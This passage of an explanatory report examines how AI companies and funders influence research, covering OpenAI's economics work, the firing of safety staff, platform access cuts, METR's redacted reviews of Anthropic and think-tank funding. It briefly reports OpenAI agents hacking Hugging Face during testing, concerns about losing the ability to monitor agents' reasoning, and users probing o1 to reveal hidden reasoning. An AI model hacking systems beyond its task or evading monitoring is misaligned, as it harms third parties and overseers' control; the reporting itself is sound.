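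Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a veteran political strategist, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. An economist with that reporting line can tell which findings will please his superiors, even without a ban. But no specific study that OpenAI withheld appears to have become public, so outsiders can't check whether the company blocked good research or asked for more work on a weak draft.

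Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, wrote before he left in October 2024 that the company was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". A slow and cautious review process like this can hold back awkward work even if nobody intends it to. Fortune (2024) reported that the economists on his team then moved under Chatterji.

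Fortune also recalled that Sam Altman had criticised Helen Toner in 2023 over a paper she co-wrote that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, but she wrote the paper in her job at Georgetown's CSET. The episode suggests that a researcher who accepts a role in a company may find it harder to write about that company, even in work that someone else pays for, though a chief executive can reasonably object when a director criticises the company in public.

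OpenAI has since published research on job losses. In April 2026 it released *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (OpenAI, 2026), which covered 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. Morningstar reported that the study put 18 percent of jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, which comes to about 27 million jobs. But the study found that most of those jobs were more likely to change or expand than disappear, and OpenAI filed it under "Global Affairs". In November the company published *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork that emphasised the larger budgets of AI-related projects as well as shifts in demand.

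These studies show that the topic isn't banned, but they don't rule out the selective publication that WIRED's sources described, because a company that released only its more reassuring results would publish similar papers. The results may also be reassuring because the economists are right.

Outside economists can now use some of OpenAI's data if they accept its conditions. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) offered selected researchers $25,000 each, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, so a six-month project would bring in $70,000. The company promised them independence in designing and analysing their studies, but required them to coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path" that would check accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary conditions for using private data, but "appropriate context" is vaguer and could mean anything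 from an extra footnote to a rewritten conclusion. OpenAI described the terms as preliminary, so the final contracts may define the review more narrowly.

After leaving OpenAI, Cunningham joined METR, an independent evaluator, where he works on measuring what AI systems can do, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham* page. He still does research but lost access to OpenAI's internal data.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety staff

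Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

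Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had repeatedly asked the company to remove it.

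OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. It told CNN that the violations went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator, according to Egypt Independent's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers say they were pushed out over ‘suspicious’ circumstances* (2026), but it didn't disclose what the information was. A company must be able to discipline staff who give away confidential material. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether Korbak shared something METR had no right to see or annoyed his managers by helping METR too much.

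The dismissals could chill other staff whichever account is true. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. His account is secondhand, and he had a grievance, but employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired have reason to avoid all of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company. The three former employees said in their own letter that they feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing outside auditors' access.

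## What can a company do by granting or refusing access?

A company can often stop research it dislikes by closing an account or declining a request, without suing anyone or calling a donor. Social media companies have closed off a lot of research since 2021, mostly by changing the rules for everyone rather than singling out critics. In AI, the most revealing case involves the evaluator METR, which publicly criticised Anthropic in October and November 2026 after reading its internal documents. Anthropic didn't stop the criticism, but it kept much of the evidence from being published.

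### What researchers need from AI companies

| What researchers need | How a company can withhold it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Not inviting an evaluator, or leaving it too little time | Rarely, unless the evaluator usually takes part |
| Models after release | Suspending an account or retiring the model | Suspension: only if the researcher speaks up. Retirement: yes |
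| Data on how people use the models | Ending a data agreement or never offering one | Seldom |
| Computing credits | Not renewing them | Almost never |
| Interviews with staff | Declining, or telling staff not to talk | Almost never |
| Invitations to consultations | Leaving someone off the list | Almost never |

Researchers can work around some of these losses. Someone who loses her account with one company can study a competitor's model or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. But she can't use either to find out what people ask ChatGPT, because only OpenAI has that data.

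Credits matter most for large tests. OpenAI's programme for researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits, an amount most universities could pay without help. But an evaluator who gives an AI agent 200 tasks and runs each one ten times, at $5 a run, would spend $10,000, and would have to spend it again for every new model.

Even governments can struggle to get access to models before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The reported fear in Britain was that only the US government would get to review such models, not that Anthropic was punishing the institute.

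### The Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University wanted to know how political advertisers chose their audiences on Facebook. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out most of the targeting information. In 2020 the researchers' project, the Ad Observatory, released a browser extension that copied the ads shown to volunteers, along with Facebook's explanation of why each volunteer saw them.

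That October, weeks before the presidential election, Facebook told the researchers that the extension broke its rules on automated data collection and demanded that they shut it down. They refused. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its other research tools. Edelson said this also affected more than two dozen researchers and journalists who got data through the project.

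Facebook said it was protecting privacy, because the extension collected information about people who hadn't installed it. It also cited its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The company had good reason to be careful. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app had gathered data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never used it, and the resulting settlement cost Facebook $5 billion. But the researchers replied that the people whose information the extension collected were advertisers, and Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension's code, vouched for it. Two days after the shutdown, a senior official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest".

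Edelson also said that Facebook had acted hours after she told it the team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. That study might explain why Facebook acted when it did, but it can't explain the original dispute, since Facebook had made its demand ten months earlier, before the attack.

The extension kept working because it ran in the volunteers' own browsers. AlgorithmWatch, a small organisation in Berlin, ended a similar project on Instagram in July 2021 after Facebook complained that it broke the platform's rules. Facebook denied threatening to sue, but AlgorithmWatch said it couldn't risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars. This is a clear case of a chilling effect because a named organisation said publicly that it gave up a project out of fear.

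### CrowdTangle and Twitter's data

CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook had owned since 2016, let journalists and researchers see which public posts got the most reactions, comments and shares. In 2020 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose started using it to post daily lists of the most popular links on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. He later reported that some executives thought the lists made the company look bad. They also objected, reasonably, that a post can provoke many comments without reaching many people.

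Meta, then called Facebook, broke up the team behind its CrowdTangle tool in 2021 and stopped accepting new users the next year. It closed the tool on 14 August 2024, 83 days before the American presidential election, although Mozilla and other groups had asked it to wait until January. Meta said the replacement, its Content Library, gave a fuller picture, and it does include how often people saw a post. But researchers have to apply for access and work under tighter rules, and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify.

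Twitter's change was more abrupt. Academics had been able to collect 10 million posts a month for free. In early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter ended free access. WIRED reported that the cheapest plan for large users would cost $42,000 a month, or $504,000 a year, which is more than the entire budget of many research teams. Musk said that scammers and bots were abusing the free service. The company was also losing money and had a lot of debt, so it had a commercial reason to charge for access.

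A survey of researchers, reported by Reuters that November, counted 104 affected projects, of which 30 had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to other platforms. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which ran the survey, had campaigned against the new prices, and people whose work had suffered were more likely to respond. The figures are a decent count of the damage among respondents but don't show what share of all Twitter research was lost. Researchers who considered collecting posts without permission then faced a financial risk too. Since November 2024, X (formerly Twitter) has claimed damages of $15,000 per million posts from anyone who breaks its rules by gathering more than a million in a day.

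### Punishing a critic or closing the door to everyone

Twitter's new prices affected people who used tweets to detect earthquakes as much as people who studied hate speech, so they weren't access retaliation in the usual sense. Facebook did single out the Ad Observatory, but under an existing rule and after a warning. To decide whether Facebook was retaliating, an investigator would want to know whether it tolerated other browser extensions that collected similar data for people it liked better.

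CrowdTangle's closure is harder to classify. A company that dislikes a kind of finding can close the tool that produces it, and no individual can claim to have been punished. Roose's reporting makes it plausible that Meta had this motive. But Meta also built a replacement with data that CrowdTangle never had, which would be odd if its only aim was to avoid scrutiny.

A general restriction can do more harm than a targeted one. Facebook's action against Edelson and McCoy brought them national press coverage, lawyers and support from a federal agency. Most of the researchers behind the 104 Twitter projects got none of this, and a doctoral student who changed her topic in 2023 has probably never appeared in an article about it. Researchers also can't avoid a price rise by being careful about what they write, as they can try to do with retaliation.

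### Testing AI models without permission

AI companies usually forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards or reverse-engineer the model, with good reason, since criminals do both. But a researcher has to try to bypass the safeguards to test whether they work, and the company's software may be unable to distinguish her from a criminal.

In September 2024, OpenAI emailed people who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning and warned them that they could lose access, Ars Technica reported. One of them, Marco Figueroa, managed a Mozilla programme that pays people to find security flaws in AI systems. OpenAI had said it hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage. The emails seem to have gone to anyone whose questions looked suspicious, so OpenAI probably did not single Figueroa out.

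The artist Reid Southen has a better claim that a company singled him out. He found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills, and published examples. He said Midjourney then banned him, and banned him again when he opened new accounts to continue. He and the scientist Gary Marcus described the tests in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Their article made the findings much better known, but someone who needed the account for paid work might have stopped after the first ban.

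Companies can make exceptions for research. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic told WIRED that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. University researchers don't have OpenAI's bargaining power. In March 2024, more than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour from bans and lawsuits, because they thought fear of both was discouraging safety tests.

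A company can also damage research by retiring a model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that writes code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex and that nobody could repeat those experiments without it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers who applied. OpenAI had no apparent quarrel with any of the researchers and probably planned the withdrawal just to save money and staff time.

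### What outside evaluators agree to

Evaluators who want more than a public account have to negotiate. METR has accepted various terms, and the companies have generally asked for less control over time. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out of the public version: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the public was missing. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, it considered five redactions and found most of them appropriate.

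This arrangement is sensible because it lets a company protect real secrets while an outsider checks that the company isn't also hiding bad news. But the public has to trust the outsider. Even within METR, not everyone can check the work, because METR shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality.

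METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about what METR conceded to the companies it evaluated. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models and had no right to approve the report. But METR allowed any company to withdraw without public mention until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The company with the worst results would have the strongest reason to withdraw, so an undisclosed exit could make the industry look safer than it is.

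METR also wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Because METR gave these omissions as an example of the relationships' influence, it may well have kept a few of the claims if it hadn't needed the companies to invite it back, though a careful editor might have cut them anyway. This is mild self-censorship, and few institutions have admitted to it so openly.

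One reader commented under the report that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true of the pilot, but it may be less true now that Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators. Still, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named two others the company was already using, SecureBio and Accenture, and said it was talking to several more. Anthropic could replace METR more easily than METR could find another company with equally advanced models that was as willing to give access to them.

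Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but it could test only public models if Anthropic refused it access.

### What METR published about Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR its widest access after METR had criticised the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI automating AI research. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR updated its review. On 12 August, METR staff began an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, and in October the company announced that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's.

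The next criticism was written under older, stricter terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic didn't veto the review or redact any of it. After Anthropic commented, they made minor changes to the wording and method but didn't change their conclusions.

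On 5 November, METR published two more documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Without access, METR couldn't have compared the two versions, and readers wouldn't have known that the public one sounded more certain.

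The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could report its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered.

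The unredacted material is useful but incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR calculated from benchmark scores that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which could have helped readers judge whether the change was small or very large. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is plausible because a competitor would learn a lot from knowing which methods were working. But the redactions also prevent critics from checking the company's claims about itself.

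Anthropic also limited the work by dropping, midway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, Bot Mutiny reported. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so the company wasn't suppressing a known result. But the split would interest anyone who doubts Anthropic's commitment to safety, and an evaluator can't publish a measurement it never made, even with full editorial freedom. METR also disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

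These reviews are good evidence against the simple claim that evaluators stay silent in return for access. METR criticised Anthropic several times in six months, including once when the company could have vetoed the whole text, and still got more access. The reviews are weaker evidence about other evaluators, because METR is well known and Anthropic would have embarrassed itself by suppressing a review only days after promoting its openness to outsiders. A new evaluator with one client might be much more cautious about criticising it, and a company can avoid a harsh evaluator by never inviting it. Even METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

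The reviews also suggest that a company can benefit from controlling access without silencing anyone, because it can decide which conclusions the public can check. This matters more when the evaluator's conclusion is a judgement than when it is a simple measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for auditors to check companies' claims against settled standards. If she is right, other experts need to see and debate the evidence themselves rather than rely on a trusted evaluator's summary.

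On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, calling the material highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, which would let the committee check METR's reasoning without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

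## Who pays for AI policy research?

Technology companies give money to most of the large think tanks that study AI and chips, but the disclosed gifts are usually small enough for a think tank to replace. Some of the specialised centres that work on export controls depend much more on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. The US government spends more on research than either, and since 2025 it has openly cut off funding to institutions it disagrees with. Nobody can say how much companies give in total, because many think tanks don't name their donors.

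### Company gifts to think tanks

Brookings, one of the largest think tanks in Washington, groups its donors into bands by how much they gave. The bands in its *Honor Roll* (2026) add up to between $1 million and $2.1 million from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the chip manufacturer TSMC in the year to June 2025. In the following six months, Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave at least $500,000, according to a later list from Brookings (2026).

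Three other think tanks that work on AI and chips also publish lists of their funders. CSIS's *Corporations* and CSET's *Funding Policy* give donation amounts as ranges. *Our Supporters*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), lists supporters who gave more than $10,000 in the past year, including one anonymous entry, but doesn't give amounts. The lists cover different periods, and CSET's probably adds up gifts over several years, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

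| Think tank | Nvidia | Some other AI and chip companies |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Not listed | Amazon $500,000–999,999; Meta $250,000–499,999; Microsoft and Qualcomm $100,000–249,999 each |
| CSIS | $50,000–99,999 | Amazon and Qualcomm $250,000 or more each; Google, Microsoft, ASML and Samsung $100,000–249,999 each |
| CSET | $2,500–14,999 | Google.org $1 million–9.99 million; Apple, Microsoft and Scale AI $15,000–199,999 each |
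| ITIF | More than $10,000 | Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, more than $10,000 each |

Nvidia's listed gifts to CSIS and CSET total less than $115,000, which gives it little financial leverage over either. CSET thanks Nvidia as a donor and has publicized Sam Bresnick's comments on the company's Chinese partners. If researchers at these institutions are afraid of Nvidia, its donations are probably not the main reason.

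The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) takes money from both Nvidia and Anthropic, which disagree about selling chips to China. Any conclusion its analysts reach about selling Nvidia's H200 chip there will please one donor and annoy the other. That could free them to write what they think, or lead them to avoid the topic.

In Brussels, Google and the Chinese mission to the European Union each gave Friends of Europe between €101,000 and €250,000 in 2025, according to Friends of Europe's *List of Partners in 2025* (2026), which leaves out membership fees. The economic think tank Bruegel charges every corporate member €50,000 a year and publishes what each contributor pays. Most of this money goes to its general budget, so a company that disliked a paper could withdraw its €50,000 but couldn't cancel the author's project.

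### Donors who stay hidden

The Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, tracks funding for the 75 leading US foreign policy think tanks. Thirty of them, or 40 percent, disclose no donors, according to *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in the institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft. They include the American Enterprise Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, where Matt Pottinger, one of Nvidia's best-known critics, chairs the China programme. So some supporters of chip controls also belong to think tanks that don't disclose their donors.

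The tracker counts only money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, so Nvidia's gift to CSIS wouldn't appear in its totals, even though CSIS disclosed it. No comparable database seems to track money from AI and chip companies.

Donor lists can also miss financial ties that don't involve a gift. The Searchlight Institute, a new centre-left think tank in Washington, has encouraged Democrats to regulate AI lightly and has defended data centre construction. It does not disclose its board, but the members include the Democratic donor Simone Coxe, according to The Lever's reporting in Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026). Her family's fortune comes largely from her husband Tench Coxe's investments in Nvidia, the chipmaker whose board he joined in 1993. When Searchlight launched in September 2025, the New York Times named the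 hedge-fund manager Stephen Mandel and the property investor Eric Laufer among its donors.

The Lever found Coxe's name in Searchlight's incorporation documents, which is good evidence that she was a director, but not that Nvidia paid for or asked for anything. Plenty of Democrats without Nvidia shares also want light regulation. But readers of Searchlight's work on data centres would want to know that one of its directors stood to gain from data centres, and Searchlight hadn't disclosed it.

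Some industry money goes to groups that do advocacy rather than research. Build American AI, an offshoot of a political fund called Leading the Future, planned to spend millions of dollars on advertisements for federal rather than state AI rules. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) notes that the group doesn't have to name its donors because it is a nonprofit.

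### Universities and the OpenAI Foundation

AI companies support universities with computing power as well as cash. In March 2025, OpenAI promised a group of 15 research institutions $50 million in grants, computing credits and access to its models. Credits cost the company less than their face value, and a university can't use them to pay a researcher's salary. Credits also make the donor's models the cheapest to study. Even public programmes rely on such gifts. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software to a federal pilot that gives academics access to AI hardware. Most of this support goes to computer science rather than policy research.

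The OpenAI Foundation could eventually become a far larger funder. In January 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy put its assets at about $130 billion, which made it the largest nonprofit in the United States. Nearly all of that was a 26 percent stake in OpenAI, so the foundation gains when the company's value rises. The two also shared all but one board member, so a researcher who took the foundation's money and then criticised OpenAI would be criticising the people who oversee her funder.

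So far the foundation's grants have been small for its size. It announced $40.5 million in its first large round, about 0.03 percent of its $130 billion in assets, for more than 200 nonprofits working on subjects such as civic engagement and job training. Most large private foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion in this case, but the foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and for "technical solutions to AI resilience", but it hasn't given a timetable or said whether policy research would qualify.

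One of the grants went to a critic, PICO California, a community organising network. It received $450,000 with no special restrictions on advocacy, and its director said it would stay in the coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. This is decent evidence that the foundation doesn't require its grantees to stay silent. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because PICO doesn't yet depend on the foundation for its next grant.

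OpenAI's separate $2 million programme for research on AI harms drew more suspicion. Some observers called it "grantwashing" because it could give researchers conflicts of interest while leaving the biggest risks unexamined. But a larger programme would make researchers more dependent on the company, so critics who want OpenAI to spend more on studying its own harms also need to say who should choose the researchers.

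### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds work on global health and on risks that could kill very large numbers of people, including those from advanced AI.

Between 2019 and 2021 it gave CSET $97 million, almost all of the centre's funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It gave $11.5 million over two years to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on controlling access to compute, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. It has also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported that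 it gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. RAND takes in about $470 million a year and could survive losing that money, but its AI teams might not.

Coefficient also has close links with Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company's first funding round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. That year Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit from the stake personally, but the charity will have more to give away if it kept the shares and Anthropic does well.

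CSET has depended far more on Coefficient than on Nvidia. Coefficient's $97 million was more than 6,000 times the most that Nvidia could have given within its donation band. A CSET analyst who concluded that export controls had failed might reasonably wonder how that conclusion would affect the next grant. No such analyst seems to have complained publicly, but people who fear a funder, whether Coefficient or Nvidia, rarely do.

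Transformer, a news publication funded by Coefficient, has criticized other Coefficient grantees. Its article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that companies and policy experts have exaggerated the idea of an AI race with China. It lists CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the idea's main promoters. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder. Coefficient's funding therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, although a think tank might be more cautious than a news publication.

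Other foundations are now spending more on AI, which could make researchers less dependent on Coefficient. Ten of them have promised $500 million over five years through a joint fund called Humanity AI, according to Griffin's *Humanity AI's First $18M* (2026). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for TechEquity among the fund's first grants. TechEquity's founder has called the OpenAI Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". In Europe, a similar fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Much of this money supports work on jobs, rights and democracy, so it may not help someone who studies chip smuggling.

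### Is support for chip controls itself the product of interested money?

Nvidia's lobbyists attributed chip controls to "doomers" and singled out Jason Matheny. David Sacks's phrase "doomer industrial complex" suggested an organised and well-funded movement. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. The Washington Examiner has given the most detailed account of the funding links. Moskovitz's foundation funded CSET. Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in his CSET colleague Ben Buchanan, who helped design the October 2022 chip controls. By then Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which supports the controls and competes with the Chinese developers they restrict.

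Senator Ted Cruz wrote in 2024 that large AI companies were using such appointments to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, also traces them partly to CSET and its main funder. It adds that supporters of the controls never brought in enough people who understood supply chains or China, an objection that applies whatever the funders' motives.

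The links between these people are well documented, but the motive is much more doubtful. Open Philanthropy started funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so its original motive can't have been to protect an investment in the company. Moskovitz also made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which belongs to a trade association that has opposed tighter controls. Taken together, his investments don't give him a clear financial reason to support or oppose such controls.

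The documents about Buchanan's appointment also weaken the charge. Georgetown kept paying his salary while he worked at the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so Moskovitz's money didn't ultimately fund it. Buchanan said he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Even the Washington Examiner accepts that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

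That kind of selection probably best explains Coefficient's influence. The foundation found researchers who were already worried about powerful AI or about China, and paid for them to write more and gain experience in government. As in Holman and Bruner's model, nobody had to change their mind. The result may still be unhealthy, because officials who hear the same argument from CSET, RAND and a Horizon fellow may think they have three independent opinions when one foundation has supported all three.

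The people making the charge also have financial interests. Nvidia earns money from the sales it defends. Sacks's financial disclosures listed 449 AI investments held by him and his firm, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that opposes him. These conflicts are reasons to check everyone's evidence, but they don't show whether the controls work.

Critics have extended the charge to supporters of state AI laws. Encode's founder said in 2023 that its main funders were philanthropies linked to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. OpenAI could therefore have learned without a subpoena where much of Encode's money came from, though not whether Musk had given any.

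### Companies on both sides

AI companies disagree about what the rules should be, so a researcher can't avoid trouble by favouring industry. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wants the government to stop those sales. According to Transformer, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has argued against stronger export controls. Microsoft, however, backed the GAIN AI Act.

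Safety rules can also give some companies an advantage over others. Suppose a testing requirement costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that revenue on testing, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20 percent. The larger company might welcome the rule even if it added nothing to safety. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller developers, as California did with many of the requirements in SB 53. A company may also support a rule because it thinks the rule is right, and outsiders will usually find it hard to tell which motive it has.

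AI industry money also funds political campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that AI safety advocates responded with their own network, Public First. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm. A researcher who recommends strict testing may therefore gain an ally at one AI company and an enemy at another, but she can't choose which of them has influence over her employer.

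### What would happen if one think tank lost its largest funder?

The Berlin think tank interface, which works on AI, chips and cybersecurity, publishes enough to show how much it depends on each of its main funders. Its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025* reports income of about €2.37 million for 2025. Interface's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists the largest contributions it received in narrow ranges.

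| Source | Amount in 2025 | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Stiftung Mercator | €890,001–900,000 | 38% |
| Carl Zeiss Foundation | €260,001–270,000 | 11% |
| German Foreign Office | €260,001–270,000 | 11% |
| All other gifts | About €455,000 | 19% |
| Fees and other income | About €490,000 | 21% |

The shares are approximate because the register and the accounts may count a grant in different years. The last row is probably mostly donations that interface received earlier and hadn't spent.

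The think tank interface spent €1.73 million on staff, and Mercator, a private foundation, gave it about half that amount. If Mercator left and interface cut nothing, its reserves of €875,000 would cover the gap for just under a year. About €110,000 of those reserves is software and similar assets that can't be used to pay staff, so the rest would last ten months. Interface also had €2.27 million in the bank, but it might have to return €1.29 million in donations if it didn't meet their conditions. Without Mercator, its managers would probably have to start cutting posts within a few months, beginning with the programmes that the foundation supports, which include AI and geopolitics.

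Such a loss may be less disastrous than it looks, because interface had already been through something similar. Its *Financial Transparency* listed €606,000 from the Hewlett Foundation, €350,000 from the philanthropic organisation Luminate and €346,000 from the federal culture commissioner in 2024. None of these funders appears in the 2025 register entry, which names private donors who supplied more than a tenth of all gifts and public bodies that gave more than €10,000. Some may have paid for several years in advance. Still, interface's total income rose slightly, helped by €366,000 in unspent donations and a much larger contribution from Mercator, which left it more dependent on one foundation.

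A rule limits company donations to 5 percent of interface's budget, and the organization says it generally refuses support from companies directly affected by its work. But in 2024 it took €25,000 from Siemens, an industrial company that has to follow many of the cybersecurity rules interface studies.

The line between a company and a foundation isn't always clear. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns the optics company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, which export controls keep out of China. The foundation's grant to interface funds research on Germany and Europe's supply of AI workers, and there is no sign that the foundation has tried to influence interface's work on chips. But a rule against company money wouldn't cover this grant.

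### When the government is the funder

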